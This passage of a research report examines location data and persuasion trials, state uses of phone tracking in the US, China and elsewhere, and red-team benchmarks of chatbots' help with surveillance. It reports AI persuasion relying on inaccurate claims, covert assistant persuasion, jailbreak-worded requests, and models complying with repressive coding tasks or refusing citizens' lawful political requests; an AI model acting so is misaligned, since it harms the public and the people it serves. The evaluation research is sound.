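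The effect of friends on voting is less certain. Bond and colleagues estimated that each close friend who saw the reminder raised a user's chance of voting by 0.22 percentage points. When they randomly reshuffled the messages in a simulation, chance produced effects between −0.18 and 0.17, so their estimate falls only just outside that range. The reminder without faces had no measurable effect, but that group was small enough that the study could have missed an effect of half a point.

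Now suppose a platform sends a similar reminder to 10 million people and raises turnout by 0.4 points:

10,000,000 × 0.004 = 40,000 extra votes

If a platform's reminder to vote produces 40,000 extra votes and 60 per cent of them go to one candidate, her lead grows by 8,000. If the platform sends the reminder only to people it believes support her, is right about 90 per cent of them, and still produces 40,000 extra votes, her lead grows by 32,000. For comparison, George W. Bush won Florida in 2000, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes.

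The same reminder is useless for controlling any one person, because it would almost certainly not change whether that person votes. Out of every 1,000 people who see it, about four vote who otherwise would not, assuming it discourages nobody from voting. The platform can't tell which four, because nobody can observe the same person on the same day both with and without the reminder.

Few organisations could find out whether such a message worked. If about half of people vote anyway, a trial needs roughly 245,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.4 percentage points, and the researchers need to know who voted. Smaller studies have to measure something easier to detect. *The Platform Messaging Effect (PME)* used a simulated Facebook feed. The number of participants who had heard of a coming election rose from 55 to 131 out of 267 after they saw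 reminders, but this does not show that more of them would vote.

### Phone offers and travel charges

Shops can trigger an offer when a phone comes near. In *Mobile Push vs. Pull Targeting and Geo-Conquesting*, researchers offered coupons to customers around a competitor's shops. Some customers received a notification, and others had to open an app to find the coupon. The notification raised redemption by 6.0 per cent. If 50 people in 1,000 would have redeemed the coupon without it, a 6 per cent relative rise adds three more. Both groups could get the coupon, so the trial measured the effect of the notification, not the effect of targeting people by location.

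The Marketing Science Institute summarises a trial that collected 83,370 responses in a large shopping mall over 14 days in June 2014. Customers redeemed more offers, redeemed them faster and made larger purchases when the offers were chosen from their paths through the mall than when they were chosen in other ways. Competition can reduce such gains. *Competitive Price Targeting with Smartphone Coupons* describes a trial that randomised the prices of two rival cinemas at once. Each cinema could profit from targeting phones near the other, but less so when both did it. Coupon trials are weak evidence about more sensitive uses of location, such as advertisements aimed at visitors to clinics, because a person deciding about a film has little at stake.

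Commuting is harder to shift. Hintermann, Schoeman and colleagues (2026), in *Pigovian Transport Pricing in Practice*, tracked people in Swiss cities by GPS and gave them a travel budget. For eight weeks they deducted a charge from it for the harm each trip did to others through pollution, accidents and congestion. The charge varied by time, place and means of transport. According to the University of Basel's *Transport pricing in practice*, about 3,700 people took part and congestion costs fell the most. Hintermann and colleagues estimate that the charge cut the overall harm from travel by 4.6 per cent, mainly because people drove less and used other transport instead. A later Swiss trial, by Roth, Schwab and colleagues (2025), in *Transport Pricing to Promote E-biking and Reduce Externalities*, tested a similar charge on 1,085 people who had an e-bike, a car and public transport available.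 It cut the harm by 6.9 per cent, worth 78 Swiss francs per person per year.

The participants knew that every trip cost them money, yet more than 90 per cent of the harm remained. Interventions that didn't involve money achieved even less. *What we can learn from five naturalistic field experiments* (2020) covers trials that tried to stop 68,915 employees of one large organisation from driving to work alone. Letters, emails, non-cash incentives and personalised travel plans had no positive effect.

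Changing when individuals travel may also do little for the traffic as a whole. In *Peak-Hour Road Congestion Pricing*, Kreindler (2024) tested peak-hour charges on 497 drivers in Bangalore whose phones recorded their trips. The drivers had some flexibility about when to leave, but when Kreindler simulated charges for the whole city, the gains were small. The IGC, an economic research centre, explains that an extra vehicle in Bangalore adds roughly the same delay at any level of traffic, so moving a driver from a busy hour to a quiet one mostly moves the delay too. Only people who agreed to install a tracking app took part, just over a quarter of those eligible, and they may have been more willing to adjust than the rest.

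### Games, health messages and movement orders

The 2016 launch of Pokémon Go, a phone game whose players had to walk around real streets to catch its characters, served as a natural experiment. In *Gotta catch'em all!*, Howe, Suharlim and colleagues (2016) compared the phones' step counts for young American adults who played with those who didn't. Without coercion, players took 955 extra steps a day in the first week, but the difference had disappeared by the sixth.

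Phone data let researchers measure how messages affected travel during the pandemic. Breza, Stanford and colleagues (2021) ran a randomised trial of short Facebook videos in which doctors and nurses asked people to stay at home for Thanksgiving and Christmas 2020. Millions of people saw the videos before the holidays. In counties that received more of the advertising, the distance people travelled before the holidays fell by about one percentage point more than elsewhere, and infections afterwards were about 3.5 per cent lower in areas that got the videos. As with the Facebook reminder, the effect was too small to notice in one household but mattered across a population.

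Goolsbee and Syverson's *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (2020) used phone records of visits to more than two million American businesses to compare places in the same commuting area that were under different rules. Visits fell by 60 percentage points in the spring of 2020, but legal restrictions accounted for only seven of those points. Most people were already staying away, probably because they feared infection. Few Americans faced punishment for going out, though, so the result is a poor guide to how people would behave if a state tracked their phones to check compliance.

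### Persuasion by chatbots

A chatbot can answer a person's objections, which a banner or coupon can't. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue with British adults about 707 political issues and collected nearly 77,000 responses. On a 0 to 100 scale of agreement, the average set-up moved people by 9.4 points, and they estimated that the most persuasive combination would move them by 15.9. Models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, but nearly 30 per cent of the claims in the most persuasive set-ups were inaccurate.

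In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI models beat elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points. The debaters matched the AI only after coaching, and only when the model was limited to human writing speed and length, so most of its advantage seems to come from speed and volume.

Opinions about candidates changed less. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, describe a trial with more than 2,300 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. A conversation with a chatbot raised support for a candidate by two to three points on a 100-point scale. They put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point.

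People also acted on what the chatbots told them. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked British participants to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A chatbot conversation of about seven minutes raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The models that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Opinions shifted mainly among people who disagreed, but most of the signatures came from people who already sympathised.

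Much of the effect on opinions wears off. In the 2025 study, 36 to 42 per cent of the shift remained a month after the conversations. In the study that tested the debaters, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when researchers contacted people again after five to ten months.

All these participants were paid to talk about a topic the researchers chose. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an assistant similar to commercial ones, let people get used to it for four weeks, and then randomly split 3,160 of them into groups. For some, the assistant argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the conversation offered an opening. Others used an unmodified assistant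 for eight weeks, and some of them then had one openly persuasive chat about universal basic income.

| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |

The hidden campaign moved average opinion by about a thirtieth of a standard deviation, a measure of the typical spread of people's opinions. The one-point shift in support was too small to distinguish from zero. The assistant raised the subject in only 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the people in that group never encountered it. Yet people who had more than twice as many such conversations as others moved no further, so their rarity doesn't fully explain the small effect. A passing remark in a chat about household bills is also much weaker than a sustained argument.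 Users noticed even this restrained campaign, and they rated the assistant as more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

### What personal data added

In two studies, fitting a message to its recipient made it little or no more persuasive, though campaigners often assume otherwise. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues gave some of their models each person's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and trained others on details such as age, gender and party. Personalization added 0.43 points on average and never more than one. Instructing a model to use facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with just telling it to be persuasive. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* reports that messages GPT-4 tailored to people's characteristics were no more persuasive than its general ones.

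The best-known evidence that personal data makes AI more persuasive has weakened. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) ran debates with 900 people in which some opponents knew six facts about them, such as age, education and politics. When GPT-4 had those facts, the odds of greater agreement were 81 per cent higher than with a human opponent. The researchers also reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with the facts than without them, but they withdrew that claim in an *Author Correction* (2026) after finding a calculation error. They now estimate that the facts raised the odds by 49 per cent, with a confidence interval from −3 to +128 per cent, so the study can't rule out either no benefit from personal data or a large one.

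None of the models in these trials had data on anyone's movements. A location history might help a model choose arguments, but it would probably be more useful for choosing recipients. If conversations mostly prompt people who already agree, as the petition experiments suggest, a campaign gains by finding those people, and it could start with phones recorded at its earlier rallies. The chatbot's owner would still have to get them to talk to it.

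### Manipulation and penalties

The trials support a limited version of the argument, sometimes made by critics of the location trade, that its data permit mass manipulation. A platform that reaches tens of millions of people could tip a close election with a reminder to vote, especially if it picked the recipients, possibly without anyone outside the company knowing. But the trials don't support the idea that whoever holds the data can make a population do as they wish. Even charging people for each trip did not remove most of the harm from their travel.

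Defenders of the stronger claim can reply that most experiments test a single message, whereas a determined government would contact people repeatedly and punish those who ignored it. Repetition alone didn't help much in Velez and colleagues' trial, where weekly surveys showed no sign of the effect building up. But their assistant was deliberately subtle, and anyone who disliked it could stop using it. Researchers also can't ethically threaten people at random, so no trial here measures how people respond to threats.

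Penalties work differently from messages because a person's opinion no longer has to change. Someone weighing whether to break a travel ban might compare the benefit of going with the expected penalty:

expected penalty = chance of being caught × size of the fine

If the fine for travelling is $500 and the police stop one traveller in a hundred, the expected penalty is $5, and many people will take the risk. If the police can use phone locations to catch nine in ten, the expected penalty rises to $450. The data change only the chance of being caught, not the message or the fine. Small effects in persuasion trials therefore don't put an upper limit on what a state could achieve by using location data to enforce its orders.

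Enforcement of this kind has limits too. People can leave their phones at home, and some may risk a fine to get food or medicine. Its success depends on how many officers the government can send after the people it detects, and on whether people must carry a phone, as they may have to when a state requires an app to enter shops or board trains.

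## Documented use of location data by states and campaigns

Most evidence of coercion with location data comes from individual cases that journalists, human rights groups, lawmakers and a few governments have exposed. Governments and campaigns have used the data to find particular people, detect or deter gatherings, restrict the movement of many people and choose who sees a message. In nearly every case, someone searched stored records for phones or people that met some condition. Clear examples of someone using a predictive model are rare.

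### Finding particular people

In February 2020 the Wall Street Journal revealed that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) was buying phone location data collected by ordinary apps to track immigrants. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) was buying it too. CBP had started years before it completed any assessment of the privacy risks, according to EPIC's *CBP’s Privacy Impact Assessment on Commercial Telemetry Data*. In 2023 an internal government report found that ICE and other agencies in the same department had broken federal law with such purchases. CBP promised that year to stop buying the data, and ICE said it had stopped using it.

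ICE has since started buying access to location data again. Christl and colleagues found a contract for Webloc and related software, worth up to $2.3 million, that ran from September 2025 to September 2026. Techdirt's *Docs Expose CBP's Use Of Ad Data To Track People's Movements* (2026) reports that ICE agreed to a 10 February 2026 briefing for Senator Wyden's office about the contract, then cancelled it the day before without explanation.

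Cox (2026), in *CBP Tapped Into the Online Advertising Ecosystem To Track Peoples’ Movements*, published an internal document confirming that US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) had tracked phones with advertising data. *The ad tech surveillance loophole* (2026) dates that programme to a pilot between 2019 and 2021, so the document doesn't show whether CBP buys such data now.

FBI director Kash Patel told senators under oath in March 2026 that the bureau buys "commercially available information", and he would not promise to stop buying Americans' location data (FedScoop, 2026). His predecessor gave Congress a different answer in 2023 (The Washington Times, 2026).

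The clearest record of use is from ATF, the federal firearms agency. Two lawmakers learned that it had run more than 300 Webloc searches without warrants, over 200 of them for active cases, according to ABC News' *ATF cancels phone tracking contract after lawmakers raise concerns* (2026). In a case of suspected arson at a defence contractor's site, a prosecutor and a judge objected, and the agency had to get a court order for phone-mast records instead. ATF has since cancelled the contract and says the tool did not meet its needs.

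Local police also use Webloc to investigate smaller crimes. Police in Tucson, Arizona, bought it for sex-trafficking cases and then used it to investigate burglaries and a theft of cigarettes worth thousands of dollars. They traced one suspect through phones recorded near a series of thefts. In Los Angeles, police ran 136 queries on Webloc and its companion program in 2022 and 1,319 in 2023.

All these uses were searches of past records. Webloc estimates where a phone's owner lives and works, but only by summarising them. The nearest American example of prediction uses financial data. In September 2026, Cox reported that Border Patrol has "predictive policing" units that study people's spending and have local police stop them on the road, although nobody suspects them of a particular crime.

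Foreign forces can buy the same data. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, wrote in a letter to Senator Wyden that it had received multiple reports of "adversary exploitation of commercial location data to target or surveil U.S. personnel". Techdirt's *Enemies Are Exploiting Unregulated Data Broker Location Data* (2026) quotes the letter under a headline about enemies killing troops, but the quoted passage describes reports of threats, not an attack. Wyden replied that the data could help aim missiles, drones and roadside bombs.

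The threat is plausible because reporters have followed phones out of military bases in several countries. The US government has banned the sale of location data from 736 of its own sites to six rival states. The list omits the White House and CIA headquarters, which Senator Wyden's office has criticized.

### Detecting and deterring gatherings

In the best-known attempt to frighten a crowd through its phones, people near clashes between protesters and police in Kyiv received a text message on 21 January 2014 that read, "Dear subscriber, you are registered as a participant in a mass disturbance." The wording echoed a new law under which violent protesters could be imprisoned.

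The New York Times reported that Ukraine's phone companies denied sending the message. One of them, Kyivstar, blamed a pirate mast, a portable transmitter that nearby phones connect to as if it were a real one. Nobody has proved who sent the message, though the government is the obvious suspect. Sending it required no forecast, and a sender with a pirate mast would not have needed a database either, because the device can text any phone within range. The claim that recipients were "registered" may therefore have been a bluff, but it was believable because a court had recently ordered Kyivstar to tell the police which phones were switched on near an earlier protest.

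The message seems to have failed, since protesters stayed in the streets and President Yanukovych fled a month later. Such warnings could still work in other cases, because the crowd that received this one had already chosen to face riot police. A message sent the evening before might have kept more cautious people at home, and nobody would have noticed their absence.

Tucson's police also used Webloc to monitor protests during visits by presidential and vice-presidential candidates, according to an internal department report. It isn't clear from the public account whether officers acted on what they saw. Hungary's domestic intelligence service has had Webloc since at least 2022. People who know the service told the investigative outlet VSquare that it could use such tools against journalists and the opposition. Their concern is reasonable, since Hungary had already used spyware on both,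 but it isn't evidence that the service has used location data against them.

### Restricting the movement of many people

The authorities in Xinjiang, in western China, have used location data against a whole population. About 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live there, and the government has detained up to a million of them in camps. The police run the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which collects data on everyone in the region. For its report *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the phone app that officials use with the platform, and a Berlin security company reverse-engineered it.

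The platform tracks people's phones, identity cards and vehicles. It flags someone who leaves their registered home area without police permission, whose phone goes "off-grid", who uses a phone registered to somebody else or who uses more electricity than normal. It then sends officials instructions to investigate and alerts checkpoints. The limits on a person's movement depend on how dangerous the authorities consider that person. Some people can't enter public places, some can't leave their home district or the country, and others are under house arrest or in detention.

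The platform's builder, a state-owned military contractor, promised a programme that would predict terrorism, and official purchasing documents mention "predictive warnings". But Human Rights Watch found that much of the system appears to follow simple, fixed rules. Under one of them, officials should investigate a driver who isn't the car's registered owner. The investigators couldn't log in or see the central system, so they don't know whether it also uses more advanced analysis. The version they examined dates from November 2017 and may differ from what the police use now. Also in 2017, the contractor opened a laboratory with the police, and its list of research topics suggests that they wanted to predict everyday behaviour and resistance.

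The platform's simple rules were enough to cause serious harm. According to a leaked bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, the platform listed 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious during one week in June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them (64 per cent) to "education and training", the official name for the camps, and placed another 706 in criminal detention. China's embassy in London called the leaked documents fabricated.

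The Xinjiang authorities have accepted the kind of workload that MoveGPT's many false alarms would create. Since 2014 they have sent 200,000 officials to visit and monitor households, and one official lamented that colleagues' eyes were "tired and reddened" from the work. A government willing to detain innocent people has little need for an accurate model. But the platform combined locations with many other kinds of data, so we can't tell from this case how much the location data contributed.

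The second Chinese case involved far fewer people, and the authorities confirmed it. During the pandemic, people in China needed a green code on their phones to board trains and enter buildings, and a red code could mean quarantine. In spring 2022, several rural banks in Henan province froze their customers' deposits. When customers travelled that June to the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, to demand their money, many saw their codes turn red although they had no link to any infection.

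After a public outcry, Zhengzhou's Communist Party discipline office announced that officials had ordered red codes for 1,317 depositors, and it punished five officials. Only 446 of the depositors had scanned a code on arriving in the city. The other 871 were elsewhere and had scanned a Zhengzhou code that somebody sent them. So the officials had connected a list of bank customers to a system that could stop people from travelling, without predicting who would protest or even checking where people were.

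Depositors still protested in Zhengzhou on 10 July, and men in plain clothes attacked them. By then the scandal had made red codes harder to use, so the protest is weak evidence about whether the codes would have worked.

### Choosing who sees a message

Anti-abortion groups have used location data to target advertisements. In 2017 Massachusetts reached a settlement with an advertising firm that had sent advertisements to the phones of women at or near reproductive health clinics in other states. Press reports and a 2024 letter from Senator Wyden revealed a larger campaign, in which an advertising agency working for an anti-abortion group used a broker's data to reach visitors to about 600 Planned Parenthood clinics in 48 states. Techdirt calls the content dangerous health disinformation. Some of the advertisements suggested that a woman who had taken the first of two abortion pills could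 still save the pregnancy, a claim that the main American body of obstetricians says science doesn't support.

The campaign needed only a search for phones recorded at certain addresses to choose its audience. The advertising platforms may then have used models to predict which of those people were likely to click, as they do for any advertiser. No trial measured whether the campaign changed anyone's decision. It was harmful even if it changed none, because a woman who sees such an advertisement after a private appointment learns that a stranger may know where she has been.

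Political groups have also used location data to find supporters. Before the 2020 election CatholicVote, a conservative group, claimed to have identified 199,241 Catholics in Wisconsin who had been to church at least three times in 90 days. If a reminder raised turnout among them by 0.4 percentage points, as Facebook's did in 2010, it would produce about 800 votes in a state that Joe Biden won by about 20,700. A campaign with only these data and this kind of message would therefore rarely decide a state, though a few hundred votes can decide a local race.

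### Disasters and epidemics

Relief agencies and health officials use the same records. After the earthquake in Haiti in January 2010, Linus Bengtsson and colleagues in Sweden used pseudonymised data on the positions of 1.9 million SIM cards to estimate that about 630,000 people had left the capital within 19 days. A later United Nations household survey found a similar pattern of where people had gone, which is better confirmation than most surveillance cases have. The researchers made these estimates after the event, but when cholera broke out later that year, they took less than 12 hours from receiving the data to send relief agencies reports on people leaving the affected area.

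A follow-up study of the same records did involve prediction, and found that people who fled tended to go where they had spent Christmas and New Year, presumably to relatives. With such data, an aid agency could send food to the right towns before the displaced people arrived, and a police force could guess where people from a rebellious district would hide.

South Korea's health officials used a method similar to the one in Kyiv. In March 2020, after an outbreak at a call centre in Seoul, they used phone locations to find people who had spent more than five minutes near the building, and sent 16,628 text messages telling them to avoid contact with others and get tested. The messages offered help instead of threatening punishment, and the officials published what they had done. The outbreak study has no comparison group, so it can't show how many infections the messages prevented.

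Elisa Long and colleagues used the locations of 2.7 million phones to study evacuation from Hurricane Irma, which hit Florida in 2017. They estimated that 34 per cent of likely Trump voters left their homes, compared with 45 per cent of likely Clinton voters. Emergency planners could use such results to decide where to knock on doors before the next storm, but the study did not help anyone evacuate. Reports of beneficial uses often come from the people who ran the projects, who have reason to describe them favourably.

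### Does surveillance reduce protest?

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues compared Chinese prefectures to find out whether police surveillance reduces protest. They studied facial recognition, so their results bear only indirectly on phone locations. According to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*, their data covered 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020, taken from the news-event database GDELT, and nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019.

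Beraja and colleagues first asked whether unrest leads the police to buy facial-recognition AI. Purchases rose slightly just before an episode of unrest and much more in the quarter after it. Because a booming city might have both more protests and more money for AI, they repeated the test using only the unrest that could be explained by local weather, which doesn't depend on police budgets. The results were similar. Police in places with unrest also bought more high-resolution cameras.

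Measuring whether the AI then reduces unrest is harder, because police buy it where they expect trouble. A simple comparison could make AI look like a cause of protest. Beraja and colleagues therefore measured how strongly the weather affected unrest in places with more or less police AI. In simplified form,

unrest = a × weather + b × (weather × police AI) + other factors

where "weather" is higher when conditions favour protest. If b is negative, the same good weather brings fewer extra protests where the police have more AI. The invented figures below show the idea.

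| Prefecture | Protests in poor weather | Protests in good weather | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little police AI | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Much police AI | 5 | 7 | 2 |

Beraja and colleagues found that good weather added fewer protests in Chinese prefectures whose police had bought more AI. AI bought by other government departments had no such effect, which suggests that police use was the cause, rather than general wealth or modernity. Past unrest didn't explain the pattern either.

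The companies also benefited. Two years after its first contract with police in a place with recent unrest, a firm produced about 49 per cent more software products, including commercial ones, and such firms became three times as likely to start exporting. One explanation, from an earlier study by Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, is that government contracts give firms data they can also use to build commercial products.

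Some doubts remain about the effect on protest. GDELT counts only protests reported in the news, and a police force that buys more AI may also get better at keeping protests out of the news. Prefectures with more police AI may also have better police in other ways, which the comparison with other departments' purchases wouldn't detect. The study found that forces with more AI later hired fewer staff and moved towards skilled desk jobs, so the AI was part of a wider reorganisation. Beraja and colleagues don't attribute China's political stability mainly to AI, and they acknowledge that they infer the political motive for a contract from its timing.

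If the effect is real, it probably works through fear of penalties, because facial recognition makes the police more likely to identify a protester.

### Secrecy and missing cases

What the public knows depends heavily on who is willing to disclose it. Christl and colleagues sent 96 information requests to authorities in 14 European countries and to EU bodies. Five British police forces confirmed that they held no information on Webloc, while 39 would neither confirm nor deny holding any. In Texas, a journalist contacted 80 public defenders' offices and a network of more than 60 immigration lawyers. None pointed to a court record that mentioned Tangles, the program that Webloc comes with, although nearly 20 sheriff's offices in the state had access to it. A civil liberties lawyer concluded that either the software was a waste of money or the police were hiding it from the courts.

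The United States looks like the heaviest buyer partly because it has public contracts, freedom of information laws and senators who ask about the purchases. Even there, disclosure is uneven. The intelligence agencies published their first statistics on buying commercial data in September 2026, but federal law enforcement has released nothing equivalent, as Sherman (2026) complains in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?* Purchases are easier to establish than their results, because a contract shows that an agency could search the data, while evidence of what it found usually stays in police files.

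The cases that become public also overrepresent abuse, because reporters and campaigners look for it. Webloc's seller says its customers have found kidnapped children, but such successes may never become public, and neither may hundreds of searches that find nothing. So nobody can use the public cases to estimate what share of searches is abusive, or how often the data help.

The record contains few predictive models, which is hard to interpret for the same reason. In Kyiv and Zhengzhou, people could see a message or a red code on their phones and show it to a journalist. If police used a forecast to close a station before a crowd formed, travellers would see the closure but not the forecast.

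## Tests of whether chatbots help with mass surveillance

Researchers have tested chatbots with hundreds of requests for help with surveillance and repression. Anyone can run such a test by sending a request and recording the answer, whereas police files seldom show whether an AI model helped with an operation.

### How the tests work

Companies train chatbots to refuse some requests. To measure how reliably chatbots refuse, researchers write a set of requests, send them to a model and score each answer as help or refusal. They need a scoring rule because many answers fall in between. For example, if a tester asks for a system that ranks a city's residents by how likely they are to join a protest, the chatbot might supply a full design, with or without a paragraph on privacy law, describe such systems in general terms, or decline and then outline one anyway.

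Reading every answer takes a long time, so most studies use other language models as judges. Researchers then have people score a sample and compare the two using Cohen's kappa (κ), which allows for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose a person and an AI judge each label 60 of 100 answers as help, and their labels match on 90 of the 100. They would match on about 52 by chance (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52), so κ is (0.90 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52), or 0.79.

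*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) reran 19 public safety tests on 18 models. Its two AI judges scored 0.78 and 0.79 for agreement with human readers, who scored 0.82 for agreement with each other. On requests about manipulating populations, the AI judges' scores fell to 0.66 and 0.71. One judge, a Claude model, also refused to score 12 of the sampled answers.

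### Surveillance requests to ChatGPT

*ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, 2026) tested the public ChatGPT website with 110 requests between March and May 2026, each in a fresh session without logging in. The requests covered seven categories based on earlier research and on surveillance systems that governments and companies already use. Hussain read every answer by hand. ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of the 55 requests written in plain language.

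| Category | Plain requests | Answers with substantive help |
|---|---|---|
| Systems combining several methods | 4 | 4 |
| Physical systems, such as camera networks | 7 | 6 |
| Targeting individuals, writing surveillance code, or inferring private facts | 26 | 17 |
| Disinformation and censorship | 11 | 4 |
| Automated monitoring with little human review | 7 | 2 |
| **Total** | **55** | **33** |

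Hussain worded the other 55 requests to try to get around ChatGPT's safeguards, and it helped with 40 of them. The two sets asked for different things, so the difference between 33 and 40 doesn't measure how much the wording mattered.

Several of the plain requests concerned movement. One was about number-plate cameras across a metropolitan area, and the answer explained how software could turn the sightings into routes and lists of regularly visited places. Another was about an AI tool that a government could use to suppress protest. ChatGPT declined to give instructions for identifying or suppressing dissidents, but in the same answer it described how a system would combine camera footage, phone records and location data to identify organisers, and how models could forecast where demonstrations might start.

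It is hard to say how common such answers are, because Hussain counted only refusals that came with computer code. Three of the 110 first answers were of this kind, and in each the code did a narrower or safer version of the task. Hussain judged that one of the three still helped, but HarmBench, an automatic classifier, labelled all three harmless. A company that relies on such a classifier could miss answers that help.

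The result also depends on the scoring rule. For the plain requests, Hussain's own reading gave 60 per cent and HarmBench gave 57 per cent. StrongREJECT, a classifier that scores specific and convincing answers higher, gave an average of 35 out of 100, so many answers helped without being very specific or convincing. Hussain was the only human reader, though two AI judges agreed with 84.5 to 95.5 per cent of the labels.

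Some of the 33 requests have ordinary uses. One was about monitoring the drivers of a vehicle fleet, including for signs of tiredness, which a haulage firm might want to do for safety. Another was about where to put cameras to cover as much of a city as possible. Counting every answer to such requests as a failure overstates how readily ChatGPT helps with repression. Hussain accepts that surveillance has legitimate uses and that much of the information is already available in manuals and forums, but argues that a chatbot can assemble and adapt it in one conversation. This would matter most to people or governments with little technical skill. The argument is plausible, but the study did not compare ChatGPT with an ordinary web search.

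### Requests with no innocent reading

*SocialHarmBench* (Pandey, Le and colleagues, 2025) tried to avoid this ambiguity by leaving out any request that could plausibly be harmless. Its 585 requests cover seven kinds of political harm, and 98 concern surveillance, such as a request for fake online personas to infiltrate and monitor political groups. Many refer to real events, including the work of the Gestapo and Stalin's purges. The study used HarmBench to judge the answers of eight models.

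| Model | Harmful answers to surveillance requests |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 16% |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 31% |
| Mistral 7B | 36% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 36% |

The five models with the highest rates are small ones that anyone can download. All eight date from 2025 or earlier, and newer versions have replaced most of them, so the table is mainly of historical interest.

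Pandey and colleagues name historical revisionism, propaganda and political manipulation as the models' weakest areas. But in their results, the eight models gave harmful answers to an average of 23 per cent of surveillance requests, compared with 13 per cent for political manipulation. Claude Sonnet 4, the most cautious model overall, had its worst results on surveillance. The paper's combined scores are unreliable because they don't match its results by category. For example, Claude's combined score is 0.8 per cent, but weighting its seven category rates by the number of requests gives about 2.5 per cent.

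The HarmBench classifier labelled GPT-4o's answers harmful for 16 per cent of these surveillance requests and ChatGPT's answers harmful for 57 per cent of Hussain's plain requests. The classifier was the same, so the difference comes from the models, how the researchers accessed them, or the requests. The requests probably explain much of it, since a chatbot can recognise the harm in a plan to infiltrate a political group more easily than in a camera network that somebody will misuse.

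Pandey and colleagues also tested how often downloadable models still refuse after someone alters their parameters. After the alterations, more than 90 per cent of the answers were harmful for nearly every model and category. The refusals that a company trains into such a model therefore restrict only users who don't alter it.

### The Dictatorship Eval

In *The Dictatorship Eval* (2026), Andrew Hall drew on the methods of past authoritarian governments to write 138 scenarios, which include building a mass surveillance system, spreading disinformation and using customer data to find a company's critics. In March 2026 he tested five models at six levels of difficulty, from an open request to a harmless-looking programming task inside a repressive system. AI judges scored each answer from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counted as resistance. No model judged itself.

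Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every open request, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most of them. Grok 4 complied with half and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80 per cent. For example, GPT-5.4 declined to build a system that would disrupt protests and use facial recognition to identify their organisers. DeepSeek produced a "Civic Responsibility Score" that penalised people for attending unauthorised protests.

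The differences almost disappeared when the models were given a programming task. Hall gave them code that plainly belonged to an authoritarian project and asked for a routine change, and all five complied nearly every time. GPT-5.4 fixed a bug in a social credit database without questioning what the database was for. Claude Opus 4.6 once refused to improve code for finding and disrupting political dissidents, but Hall describes such refusals as very rare.

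This is the most worrying result in the study because real misuse can look like this. Hussain cites a February 2025 report in which OpenAI said it had banned accounts it linked to China for using ChatGPT to debug a tool for monitoring social media. The tool was meant to find human rights demonstrations and pass the information to the Chinese authorities. An agency that already has its software mostly needs help keeping it running. A single faulty function may not reveal what the rest of the software does, but in Hall's tests the purpose was obvious.

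Newer models may do better. The blog post *The Alignment Tax*, by Live in the Future, copied scores from the test's public leaderboard on 20 July 2026. The leaderboard then covered 20 models, 103 unpublished scenarios and nine levels of difficulty. Claude Fable 5 resisted 91 per cent of the scenarios, Kimi K3 90 per cent, GPT-5.6 Sol 85 per cent and DeepSeek V4 Pro 12 per cent. These second-hand figures need caution, because the post says both that Llama 4 Maverick resisted nothing and that it refused every direct request. If the figures are roughly right, a developer's nationality is a poor guide to how well its model resists, since Kimi and DeepSeek both have Chinese developers.

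Companies can also train their models on the test. Hall's newsletter, Free Systems, reports that Anthropic used the Dictatorship Eval, under the name "Undermining liberal democracy", to train and evaluate Claude Opus 4.8, and that the model's score rose. The training may have taught the model to recognise authoritarian projects in general, or only ones that resemble Hall's scenarios. Hall therefore wants new scenarios that stay secret until after the models are tested. Neither the newsletter nor the original study gives a separate score for surveillance.

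### Refusals that serve a government

All these tests treat refusal as the right answer. But a model may also refuse to help the people a government wants to control.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, wrote 216 political requests in the voice of an ordinary citizen, all for lawful and peaceful activity. Each request had three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, which differed only in the names of the cities and the government. The researchers sent them to ten models, four from Chinese companies, four from American companies and two small downloadable ones. Two AI reviewers labeled the answers and closely matched human readers on a sample of 480 (κ = 0.94).

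| Developer | Refused when set in China | Refused when set in a foreign democracy | Refused when set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| American companies | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

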